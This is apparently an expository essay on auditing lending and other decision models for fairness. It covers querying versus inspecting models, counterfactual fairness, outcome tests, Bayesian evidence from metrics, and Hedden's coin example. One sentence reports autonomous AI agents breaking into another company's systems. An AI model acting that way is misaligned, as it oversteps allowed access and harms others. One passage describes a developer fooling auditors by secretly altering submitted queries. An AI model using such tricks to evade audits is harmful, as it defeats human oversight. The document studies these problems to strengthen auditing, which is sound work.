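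With the pass mark at 0, the profiling lender and the income lender have the same approval rates. Each approves about 98 per cent of good payers in the favoured group and 50 per cent in the other. Each also approves 50 per cent of defaulters in the favoured group and about 2 per cent in the other. If one lender fails an oblivious test, the other must therefore fail it too. The two cases differ in how the data arose, and in particular in whether group membership predicts repayment by itself or only because the groups have different incomes.

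Even if the auditor obtains all the features, the records cannot settle whether a model uses income or adds the group to the financial record, because the construction makes Z equal to X + A for every applicant. The auditor can find out by querying the model with an invented applicant for whom the equation fails. For a member of the favoured group with X = 0 and Z = 3, the profiling model returns 1 and the income model returns 3. But the query does not reveal whether income determines repayment. That is a fact about borrowers, and anyone judging whether income is a justified ground for the decision needs to know it too.

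Researchers can nevertheless learn more from records by using an outcome test, which examines how decisions turned out. If approved borrowers from one group repay more often than those from another, the lender may have held the first group to a higher standard. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, applied the standard outcome test to police stops in California. It indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large law enforcement agencies, which cast doubt on its other findings as well. Their improved test suggests discrimination only where both the decisions and their results differ between groups, and it found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. However, it can't show how a lender with equal approval rates makes its decisions, because such a lender will pass whatever its grounds. The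 lottery rule will pass too.

In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) instead measure whether decisions favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent and of whether the decision-maker considered group membership. Their approach can expose harm that a search for forbidden grounds would miss, but it is not designed to identify the grounds of a decision. The plain and split rules would get the same result because they make the same decision about every real applicant.

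### Inventing applicants

An auditor who can query a model freely still has to decide which applicants to compare and what a difference in their results would mean. Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness are two attempts to make these decisions precise.

Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness as a limit on how differently a model can treat two people: their chances of approval can differ by no more than the distance between them for the task at hand. If only income matters to creditworthiness, two members of group B with incomes of 60 are at distance 0, even if one has two years in the job and the other has six. The split rule violates the condition because it approves one and rejects the other. Strictly speaking, the plain rule violates it too, because it rejects an applicant with an income of 49 and approves one with an income of 50, although the two are close. Dwork and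 colleagues allow decisions to be partly random for this reason, so that the chance of approval can rise gradually with income.

The result also depends on who counts as a person in this definition. Dwork and colleagues assume a set of real individuals, not every possible combination of features. The two rules never disagree about the 200 real applicants, so if the plain rule satisfies the condition for them, the split rule does too. The split rule can fail where the plain rule passes only if the auditor also counts people who might apply. Counting them seems right for a lender who will keep using the rule, since someone from group B with a good income and a new job may apply later.

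Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where they belong to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it with the help of a causal model, a set of equations that states how each feature depends on others and on background factors U that nobody observes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a,

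P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other group a′. The expression A←a′ means that group membership is a′, and that everything the causal model derives from group membership changes accordingly.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put invented numbers on it, say a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to group B. Take a driver from group B whose liking for red is 5. The calculation has three steps:

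1. Infer the background factor. This driver's aggression must be 3.
2. Change the group from B to A.
3. Recalculate the rest. The liking for red falls to 3, while aggression stays at 3.

An insurer that sets its price by how much a driver likes red would charge this driver for 5 points in the real world and 3 in the imagined one. It is not counterfactually fair, even though it is never told which group anyone belongs to. An insurer that also subtracts 2 points for members of group B would charge for 3 points in both worlds, so it is counterfactually fair.

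Suppose an auditor runs the obvious query, changing the group from B to A and leaving the liking for red at 5. The insurer that overcharges group B quotes the same price as before, while the other insurer's price rises from 3 points to 5. The auditor would therefore clear the wrong insurer. To interpret the answers correctly, the auditor needs to know why members of group B prefer red cars, which querying the model cannot reveal. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the causal equations is a strong assumption.

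Whether the lending rules are counterfactually fair depends on what determines applicants' incomes. If employers underpay members of group B, some applicants would have earned more in another group, so neither the plain rule nor the lookup rule is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues accept a stronger consequence, that if group membership affects whether people default, even a perfect prediction of default is not counterfactually fair. Many lenders would reject that conclusion, but the disagreement would be about what lenders owe to people whom others have treated unjustly, not about how the model works.

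### Changing race and holding the rest fixed

A more fundamental objection is that there may be no such thing as changing only a person's race or sex. Researchers have long tested human employers in ways that seem to do this. In a famous experiment, they randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*).

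Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the usual interpretation of such experiments. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Like the résumé experiment, the sketch changes the sign of race and keeps everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this reduces race to skin colour, names and other signs. If slavery, segregation and unequal access to work have made the racial categories what they are, then race also affects what a person's other characteristics mean, and two candidates who differ in race are not otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, so a measured effect cannot establish discrimination without a moral account of why the treatment is wrong.

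In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the objection at causal models. These models assume modularity, which means that one causal link can be changed without changing the others. The paper's main example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, because women more often applied to departments with few places. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better. The usual causal analysis treats sex as a cause of department choice and tests whether sex also affects admission directly. To do this, an auditor would hold the department fixed, change the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes.

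Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in society, not an effect of sex. They compare sex to religion. The Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it would be odd to remove them and then ask what effect being Catholic has. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) similarly concludes that the counterfactual approach may need an incoherent theory of categories such as race.

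Queries are still useful despite this objection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that one can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe what happens. An auditor can just as easily change a B to an A on a form. If the split rule then changes its answer from no to yes, the test has shown how the rule treats that entry, whatever race or sex turns out to be. The objection is more damaging to the claim that a model doesn't discriminate if changing the group never changes its answer. The plain rule passes every such test, but if lower pay is part of what belonging to group B means in that society, the auditor has held pay fixed when it should have changed with the group.

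Mossé and colleagues defend causal tests by treating race as a higher-level description of many lower-level facts. They compare this to a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and, at a more general level, because it is red. Similarly, changing a name or a school on a résumé can count as changing race, provided the researcher states which lower-level facts make up race. Modularity then causes no difficulty, because nobody expects to change an object's colour without changing its shade.

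This keeps the résumé experiment usable, but a change of race can now correspond to several different changes on the form. The auditor could change only the name, or the school and the neighbourhood as well. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this choice involves moral judgement, and different choices can lead to different verdicts on the same model. The similarity measure that individual fairness requires called for the same kind of judgement. An auditor who can query the model freely can run any comparison, but still has to justify the one they choose.

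### When no query finds a difference

The lookup rule gives every possible applicant the same answer as the plain rule. Its code might be "if the applicant is in group A, require 50; if the applicant is in group B, require 50". Reading this code would immediately show an auditor that the rule checks the applicant's group, which submitting applications could never reveal.

But the lookup rule probably doesn't treat anyone unfairly. Every applicant gets the same answer as under the plain rule, and would still get it from the lookup rule if they belonged to the other group and were otherwise the same. An applicant might reasonably object to the lender collecting the information, but that is a complaint about privacy. Under the split rule, by contrast, a member of group B with a good income and a new job can point to a member of group A who got the loan on the same facts. So the kind of reasoning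 that unlimited querying cannot detect is also the hardest to call unfair.

Retraining poses a difficulty for this conclusion. Suppose the lender retrains the model on new data next year, and the pass mark for group B becomes 55. The lookup rule could change in this way because it stored a separate pass mark for each group, whereas the plain rule, with only one pass mark, could not. The lookup was harmless but made a later harm possible, and querying this year's model would not have revealed that risk.

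*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the screener, the model that scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from past cases. This year's lookup rule and next year's rule are different screeners from the same trainer. Next year's rule is unfair, and an auditor can discover this by submitting two applicants with incomes of 52, one from each group. Reading the code this year would have revealed a risk. Knowing about the risk is valuable, especially if nobody plans to test the model again for a while, but the risk does not make this year's decisions unfair.

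A lookup is also not a very reliable sign of danger. After retraining, the plain rule could start using postcode as a proxy for the group. Conversely, using the group can remove a bias. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm that receives students' race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for this.

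To judge what retraining may do, an auditor needs to know what data the trainer will use, what the new model will be trained to predict and which features it may use. The current model's weights do not contain this information. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

### The case for behaviour alone

People who think that testing behaviour is enough can use the lesson of the lookup rule to argue that a forbidden ground is not a ground of the decision at all if it never affects the answer for any possible applicant. If it does affect answers, querying the model can in principle reveal it. The best versions of this position add that looking inside a model is less informative than it sounds, and that querying gives better evidence than anyone ever gets about human decision-makers.

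In *Against Interpretability* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, which they might reach in other ways. Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who is asked why they gave an answer and responds "with an account of how their neurons are firing". That account could be accurate and still give no reason for the answer.

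The comparison works well for a large neural network, where a rejected applicant cannot learn from a list of weights whether the rejection was justified. It works less well for the split rule, because the objectionable ground is written in its code. A causal account can be useful without justifying a decision, as long as it shows which facts about the applicant made the difference, so that people can argue about whether those facts should count. Querying the model can often supply such an account too. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up interpretability.

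Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that to judge whether to trust a model, one must be able to run it at will, and that this is enough. Shen treats a model as a function that always returns the same output for the same input, counting any random seed as part of the input. On this account, trusting a model means expecting it to fulfil a contract that specifies tasks, a range of cases and a standard of success. Support for that expectation comes from "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. For example, a certificate might pair a model's poor performance on a fairness test with the conclusion that the model is probably unfair, by that test's definition, on similar data. Shen reasons that anyone who can run the model on any data can check any such contract, and so does not need to see inside the model.

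As Shen says, the result follows almost directly from the definitions. A contract must be something a computer can calculate from behaviour, and Shen urges people who care about ethical principles to state them in that form. This is possible for the split rule, where the contract could require that members of groups A and B with the same income and years in the job always receive the same answer. A contract that forbids consulting the group at all, even when doing so has no effect on the answer, would fall outside Shen's framework. That is a real restriction, but the lookup rule suggests that little is lost by it.

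Shen argues that querying is necessary. Someone can trust a simple program after reading it, but engineers test complicated ones no matter how carefully they have read the code. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that one must run an algorithm to know what it will do. Large networks are harder still to inspect, because interpretation methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The last row of the table above is therefore accurate for rules of two or three lines, but an auditor may have every weight of a modern network and still not know whether it uses the split rule.

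Kleinberg and colleagues compare algorithms with human decision-makers, who may lie about why they rejected a candidate and often do not know. An eye-tracking study they cite found that recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé. Nobody can make a recruiter forget a résumé and judge it again with one line changed. But a court can ask how an algorithm's decision would have differed if a particular feature had been different, for as many candidates as it likes. It can also ask which data the algorithm was trained on and what it was trained to predict.

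This is a strong reason to prefer an accessible algorithm to an inscrutable manager, but it doesn't justify relying on queries alone. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store training data and other records, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. In their example of police recruitment, a department that trains its model to predict arrests will hire officers who make many arrests, while one that trains it to predict good relations with the community will hire different people. Queries would show which candidates each model ranks highest, but the decision that most needs scrutiny is the choice of what to predict, which people made before the model existed.

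### Limits on querying

Testing every possible applicant is possible in principle but can take far too long. If an application has 20 features with ten possible values each, there are 10²⁰ possible applicants. At a million queries a second, an auditor would need about three million years to try them all. Random sampling is not a safe substitute, because it can miss rare exceptions. Suppose a rule matches the plain rule except for one in every 100,000 possible applicants. With 10,000 random queries, the auditor would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding an exception.

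A sensible auditor could start from real applications and change one feature at a time, rather than choosing queries at random. This takes only 180 queries for each applicant and would quickly expose the split rule. For example, if an approved member of group B has an income of 60 and six years in the job, changing the six years to two makes the model reject the application. But the method misses a rule that alters the decision only when two features change together. It also depends on a form with fixed fields, whereas a language model accepts any text.

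Shen concedes that coming to trust a model by querying it may take "enormous effort" in practice, and that knowledge of the internals can reduce that effort. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis of feature importance shows that an image classifier uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so the next step is to test it on pictures of spoons without sauce. Similarly, an auditor who sees that a lending model uses years in the job for only one group knows what kind of fictional applicants to test it with. Inspection and querying are most useful together, because the auditor can form a hypothesis from the internals and test it with queries.

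Many auditors cannot query models freely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers often depend on black-box access, and that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and model designs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide whether to grant even this access. On Shen's scale, someone who uses a company's model through a website that limits the number of requests cannot run it at will, and so lacks the access Shen considers necessary.

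*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example from outside fairness. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions set in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much different resources help an auditor. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to examine other models, and varied how much of a model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. In one experiment the probes estimated the demographic parity gap of 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. This gives the behavioural view only limited support,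 because the demographic parity gap is by definition a difference in average outputs, so access to the internals could add little.

In another experiment, with 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different application from the one the auditor had submitted. A lender with the split rule could easily do this. If the auditor submitted an application from a member of group B with an income of 60 and two years in the job, the lender could secretly change the two to a five, run the model and report its real output, an approval. The split rule would then look the same to the auditor as the plain rule.

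Access to the internals was decisive here, and the early layers of the network helped most, presumably because they still carry much of the detail of the application the model actually received. The classifiers were small, and Goyal and colleagues note that other audit methods might do better with the same resources. Still, the argument from the lookup rule assumed that the answers came from the model in use and responded to the auditor's questions. An auditor who has to take the developer's word for both is testing only the developer's account of the model's behaviour.

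## How strong is the evidence that fair outcomes give?

Many people who want to judge a lender's model cannot query it at all and know only a few summary figures. Lipton's argument tells them that equal approval rates do not prove that the model decides on acceptable grounds. It doesn't follow that equal rates tell them nothing. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, compares fairness metrics to fingerprints on a murder weapon. The murderer may have worn gloves, and an innocent owner's prints may be on a stolen weapon, so the prints are neither necessary nor sufficient for guilt, but detectives are right to look for them. Similarly, Fleisher argues, meeting a metric can be evidence that a system is fair and violating it can be evidence that it is unfair, although further facts may outweigh or cancel either. (The US Supreme Court said something close to this in the Furnco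 case of 1978, when it treated a racially balanced workforce as relevant to an employer's motives but not conclusive.)

### Weighing a passed test

How strong the evidence is depends on how often unfair procedures pass the same test. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that a procedure is fair, meaning that it decides on acceptable grounds, gives odds of 7 to 3 that it is. After a passed test,

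new odds = old odds × P(pass | fair) / P(pass | unfair)

The likelihood ratio is the share of fair procedures that show equal approval rates divided by the share of unfair ones that do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these shares are 60 and 20 per cent, which gives a ratio of 3. Someone who was 70 per cent confident that a procedure was fair, which is odds of 7:3, should then move to odds of 21:3 after seeing equal approval rates, or 87.5 per cent confidence.

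The same calculation can be done by counting 100 such models, of which 70 are fair and 30 unfair. The test passes 42 of the fair models and 6 of the unfair ones, so 87.5 per cent of the 48 that pass are fair. Of the 52 that fail, 28 are fair, so a failed test lowers confidence that a model is fair from 70 to about 54 per cent. The result also depends on the starting point. An observer who began at 30 per cent would reach only about 56 per cent after a pass.

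Nobody knows the real pass rates for lending models, so the formula won't give an auditor a trustworthy percentage. It does show that the auditor has to ask how likely the model would have been to pass if its procedure were unfair.

### When developers train for the test

Now suppose the developer trained the model to have equal approval rates, and that this training succeeds 95 per cent of the time whatever grounds the model uses. Of 1,000 such models, 700 are fair and 300 unfair. Of these, 665 fair models and 285 unfair ones pass the test, so 70 per cent of the 950 that pass are fair, the same proportion as before the test. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result gives no evidence about whether the procedure is fair. For example, the training method that produced the hair-length rule equalised hiring rates by changing the grounds of the decision for the worse.

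This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that anyone who trains a model under a fairness constraint has to assume an exception to the law. They argue that fairness metrics are particularly sensitive to the law because they simplify complicated ideas about equality and discrimination. They question whether enforcing a metric produces the fair distribution of benefits it was meant to bring about.

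One of their examples is a model that selects patients for preventive treatment with severe side effects. Members of one group more often have the disease without symptoms, so the model misses more of them. Enforcing equal treatment rates would mean treating more people from that group with no evidence about which of them are ill, so the groups might still not benefit equally.

In another example, the constraint works as intended. Biased managers have lowered the appraisal scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount, and a model trained on those scores selects job applicants. Lowering the pass mark for that group in proportion to the bias corrects the error directly. Goodhart's law therefore has exceptions of a kind, because a developer who understands what caused a gap can sometimes remove it in a way that makes the decisions fairer. But an outsider who sees only the equal rates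 still can't distinguish this developer from one whose model rewards long hair.

Fleisher calls bad corrections of this kind "news management", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis. The example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk much more often than white people. A developer could equalise these false positive rates by raising the scores of white defendants. This would improve only the statistics, because Black defendants would be just as likely as before to receive an undeserved high score.

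A test can also be uninformative because nearly every model passes it, even if no one is trying to pass. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted result in every group, so that a 10 per cent risk of default means 10 per cent for everybody. Fleisher notes that models trained only for accuracy commonly satisfy it. Discriminatory models can satisfy it too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to limit loans to minority applicants, so it scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. When honest and dishonest lenders both pass almost every time,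 the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

### Tests that nobody trained for

The formula also suggests that an auditor can recover some of the evidence by adding a test that unfair procedures are less likely to pass than fair ones. A metric that the model was not trained to meet could serve, because training for one metric does not guarantee success on others. Suppose fair procedures pass such a test 60 per cent of the time and unfair ones 30 per cent. If the procedure passes, the observer who after the first test was 70 per cent confident that it was fair would become about 82 per cent confident.

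New populations can provide such a test. The split rule, which tests group A by income and group B by five years in the job, matched the plain rule only because both tests happened to pick the same people in group B. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where people change jobs more often. In each group, 40 of 100 applicants have the required income, but only 25 in group B have been in their job for five years. The plain rule still approves 40 from each group, while the split rule approves 40 from group A and 25 from group B. A procedure whose rates are equal because the groups are equally qualified will keep producing equal rates wherever the groups are equally qualified, but one that depends on a coincidence, or on an adjustment tuned to one set of applicants, probably won't.

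Subgroup results add evidence in a similar way, as the gerrymandered model showed. When a model passes in many subgroups that its developer never considered, each test was a chance to detect an unfair rule. But the auditor can't just multiply the likelihood ratios, because the results are not independent. An auditor who compares men with women, and then men over 40 with women over 40, is partly counting the same people again.

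These gains last only as long as developers don't train their models to pass the tests. If a developer learns which subgroups the auditor checks and adds them to the training constraints, as Kearns and colleagues did for good reasons, passing those checks also becomes weak evidence. An auditor therefore has some reason to keep part of the test private, or at least to choose it after the developer has finished training.

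### What a small sample leaves open

The calculations so far have assumed that the auditor knows the model's true approval rates. In practice the auditor sees only a sample, where chance can hide a real difference between the rates or make equal rates look different. For this reason, Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defines every metric by expected rates rather than observed ones.

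With n people in each group and an approval rate near p, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two groups is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For 200 people per group and an approval rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or nearly ten percentage points. If the lender approved exactly 100 people from each group, the data would still be compatible with a true gap of almost ten points in either direction. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,800 people per group.

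Sampling error therefore weakens a passed test as training does, by making it easier for unfair procedures to pass. Suppose every fair procedure has equal true rates, every unfair one has a true gap of five points, and a model passes if the observed gap is inside the margin. With 200 people per group, fair procedures pass 95 per cent of the time and unfair ones about 83 per cent, so a pass raises confidence that the procedure is fair only from 70 to about 73 per cent. With 2,000 people per group, the margin shrinks to about three points and unfair procedures pass only about 11 per cent of the time, so a pass raises confidence to about 95 per cent.

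Subgroup comparisons add limited evidence because the groups are often small. Among 400 applicants there may be only 20 older women and 20 older men, and the margin of error on the gap between them is about 31 percentage points. Checking many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent comparisons on a model with no true gaps, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a gap by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

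### Why fair procedures fail

In the first invented example, 40 per cent of fair procedures failed the test. A rate that high is plausible because a fair procedure can fail without bad luck in sampling. In the simplest case, the groups differ in something the decision should depend on. For example, the simulated employer who looked only at experience hired far more men than women because the men had worked longer.

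Metrics based on how decisions turned out can also mislead for a less obvious reason. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate it with the example of police officers who search cars for contraband. Suppose officers can tell that some white drivers have a 1 per cent chance of carrying contraband and others a 75 per cent chance, while among Black drivers the chances are 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. Their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers. An outcome test, which compares these success rates, would suggest that the officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, although they apply the same threshold to both groups.

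The test goes wrong because the standard concerns the marginal driver, the least suspicious person the officers would still search, while the success rate is an average over everyone they search. Most of those people are well above the margin, which is why the problem is called infra-marginality. It can also make unequal standards look equal. Suppose officers search members of one group when the chance of success is at least 10 per cent, and members of another only when it is at least 40 per cent. If everyone they search in either group has a 50 per cent chance, the success rates are identical, even though the second group's drivers with a 30 per cent chance are not searched and would have been if they belonged to the first group.

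Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations with the same statistics. In both, officers search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. In the first situation, officers search red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 30 per cent, but search blue drivers only if the chance is at least 35 per cent, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. The statistics can still match because the chances vary more widely among blue drivers in one situation than in the other.

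To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They built a statistical model that estimates the spread of suspicion in each group and the level of suspicion at which officers search. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16 per cent of searches of Black drivers and 13 per cent of searches of white drivers, which suggests discrimination against white drivers under the outcome test. The model instead estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6 per cent, but white drivers only when it was at least 9 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh. Their method must assume a particular mathematical form for the spread of suspicion, because the search and success rates alone do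 not determine the answer.

Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the point to the error rates that equalised odds compares. When two groups have different distributions of risk, accurate scores and a single pass mark will normally produce unequal error rates. Making the rates equal often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk.

### People, coins and rooms

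Hedden, a philosopher, takes this line of thought further with an example that fails nearly every fairness metric even though nobody seems to have done anything unfair. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor reads each person's label, gives them that number as a score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

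In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
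| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor satisfies calibration but violates the other ten of the eleven proposed metrics that Hedden considers, including demographic parity and equalised odds. The cause is infra-marginality, since the coins in room A are mostly clear cases and those in room B are all close to even. The usual explanation, that the groups differ in their true results, does not apply because heads are equally common in both rooms. Yet the predictor ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and makes the best possible predictions. Hedden concludes that none of the ten metrics is necessary for fairness.

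The main published reply, *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022), accepts the coin example but denies that it covers most real predictions. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a model like COMPAS has learned from thousands of other defendants and predicts what a person will do from what similar people did. Similarly, a car insurer could set a customer's price from that customer's own driving record, or from the records of other people of the same age and sex. The paper argues that the second method is wrong unless something justifies it, because it treats the customer as an example of a type and not as an individual. Preventing serious harm might justify it, but perhaps only if the burden of wrong predictions falls proportionately on different groups. A metric such as equalised odds could then be a necessary condition for fairness after all.

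Fleisher replies that the example is easy to rebuild with data from others. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all coins in a batch have the same bias, and the labels come from earlier tosses of other coins in the batch. Society then uses the predictions to distribute a scarce good it has decided to allot by lottery. The metrics fail as before, and the procedure still looks fair. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a batch of coins is not a type of person, and Viganò and colleagues themselves say that the distinction has no moral importance for coins.

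Hedden's paper contains another version that is harder to resist. In it, people are assigned to two rooms at random, and any well-calibrated model, including one trained on other people's records, predicts whether they will default on a loan. Any of the ten metrics may fail, depending on who ends up in which room, although the model plainly does not treat anyone worse because of their room. Viganò and colleagues could still say that the model wrongs people by judging them from others' data, but that complaint does not depend on the rooms. They can also make a more modest reply. Race and sex differ from random room assignments because some groups have a history of mistreatment, and for them an unequal burden of errors may matter morally in a way that the coin example cannot rule out. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to have shown which metric, if any, fairness requires.

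Calibration has critics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu argued in 2025 that no imperfect model can be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so a score never means exactly the same thing for everyone. Fleisher describes a city that must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Because the treatment is cheap and lead poisoning severely harms children, the city gives every house the maximum score. The scores are not calibrated, since Black homeowners in the example are more likely to have lead paint, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

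### When equal outcomes count against a model

Hedden accepts that violating a fairness metric may still be evidence of unfairness, and the strength of that evidence depends on the groups. The two rooms have very different mixtures of clear and doubtful cases. Hedden grants that real groups with equal overall rates of repayment or reoffending probably have more similar mixtures. If so, unequal error rates between real groups are stronger evidence of unfairness than they are between the rooms.

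Equal approval rates can also be evidence against a procedure. When two groups differ greatly in the relevant qualifications, a fair procedure will rarely produce equal rates, so equal rates suggest that something else is affecting the decisions. Suppose that in such a case 10 per cent of fair procedures would show equal rates, compared with 40 per cent of unfair ones. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter, and a pass lowers an auditor's confidence that the procedure is fair from 70 to about 37 per cent. An auditor who knew how much more experience the men had, and then saw the employer hire both sexes at equal rates, would have had good reason to ask whether hair affected the decisions.

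How much equal approval rates should change an auditor's confidence that a model is fair depends on what the auditor counts as a fair procedure. Someone who thinks an employer may fairly set separate pass marks to make up for past injustice will expect many fair procedures to produce equal rates, so equal rates need not lower their confidence at all. Fleisher recommends that evaluators first settle which moral principles apply and what they know about the circumstances, then ask what results a fair system would produce. If two auditors disagree about the principles, the same approval rates can therefore make one more confident that the model is fair and the other less confident, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

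## Do models trained for fair outcomes judge groups on the same grounds?

Passing a fairness test is good evidence of a fair procedure only if unfair procedures seldom pass, and nobody knows how often real lending models pass despite using unfair procedures. To investigate this, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, trained models on credit and income records using five established methods of training for fair outcomes, then compared how the models weighed the features of similar people from different groups. They concluded that models can satisfy the usual metrics and still apply "fundamentally different reasoning" to different groups.

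Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because their measure of reasoning also responds to ordinary differences between people. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence with a simpler experiment, in which they set a model's reliance on the protected attribute by hand.

### Matching people across groups

Popoola and Sheppard compare each person with a counterpart from the other group. They ask whether the model makes the same prediction for both, and whether it reasons in the same way about both. The answers define four regimes:

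| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | A: fully fair | B: hidden bias |
| Different prediction | C: outcome unfair | D: severely unfair |

The two loan applicants in their survey, both approved but with different weights on debt and income, would fall into regime B.

The obvious counterpart would be the same applicant with the group changed on the form. Popoola and Sheppard reject this because other features vary with the group, so the edited form may describe a kind of person who hardly exists. They look for a real person instead. An expert first lists the "financial features", which must bear on repayment, be lawful to use and not be strong proxies for the group. The counterpart is the member of the other group who has the same true result and the most similar financial features:

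counterpart of x = the x′ that minimises ‖x_F − x′_F‖, among people with the other group and the same y

Here x_F stands for the financial features, rescaled so that income in dollars does not outweigh years of employment. Requiring the same true result y is meant to ensure that the two people are equally creditworthy.

### Integrated gradients

To describe a model's reasoning about a person, Popoola and Sheppard use a feature attribution method called integrated gradients. It explains a score by comparison with a baseline, which is a reference person. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, changing all the features together. At each point it measures how fast the score would change if one feature alone increased slightly. It then averages these rates and multiplies the average by the applicant's distance from the baseline in that feature:

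IG_j(x; b) = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

In this formula, f is the model's score, x the applicant, b the baseline and j the feature, while α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The attributions for all features add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in score between the applicant and the reference person. If a model gives 3 points per thousand of income, the attribution for income is 30 points for an applicant who earns 60 thousand when the baseline is 50 thousand.

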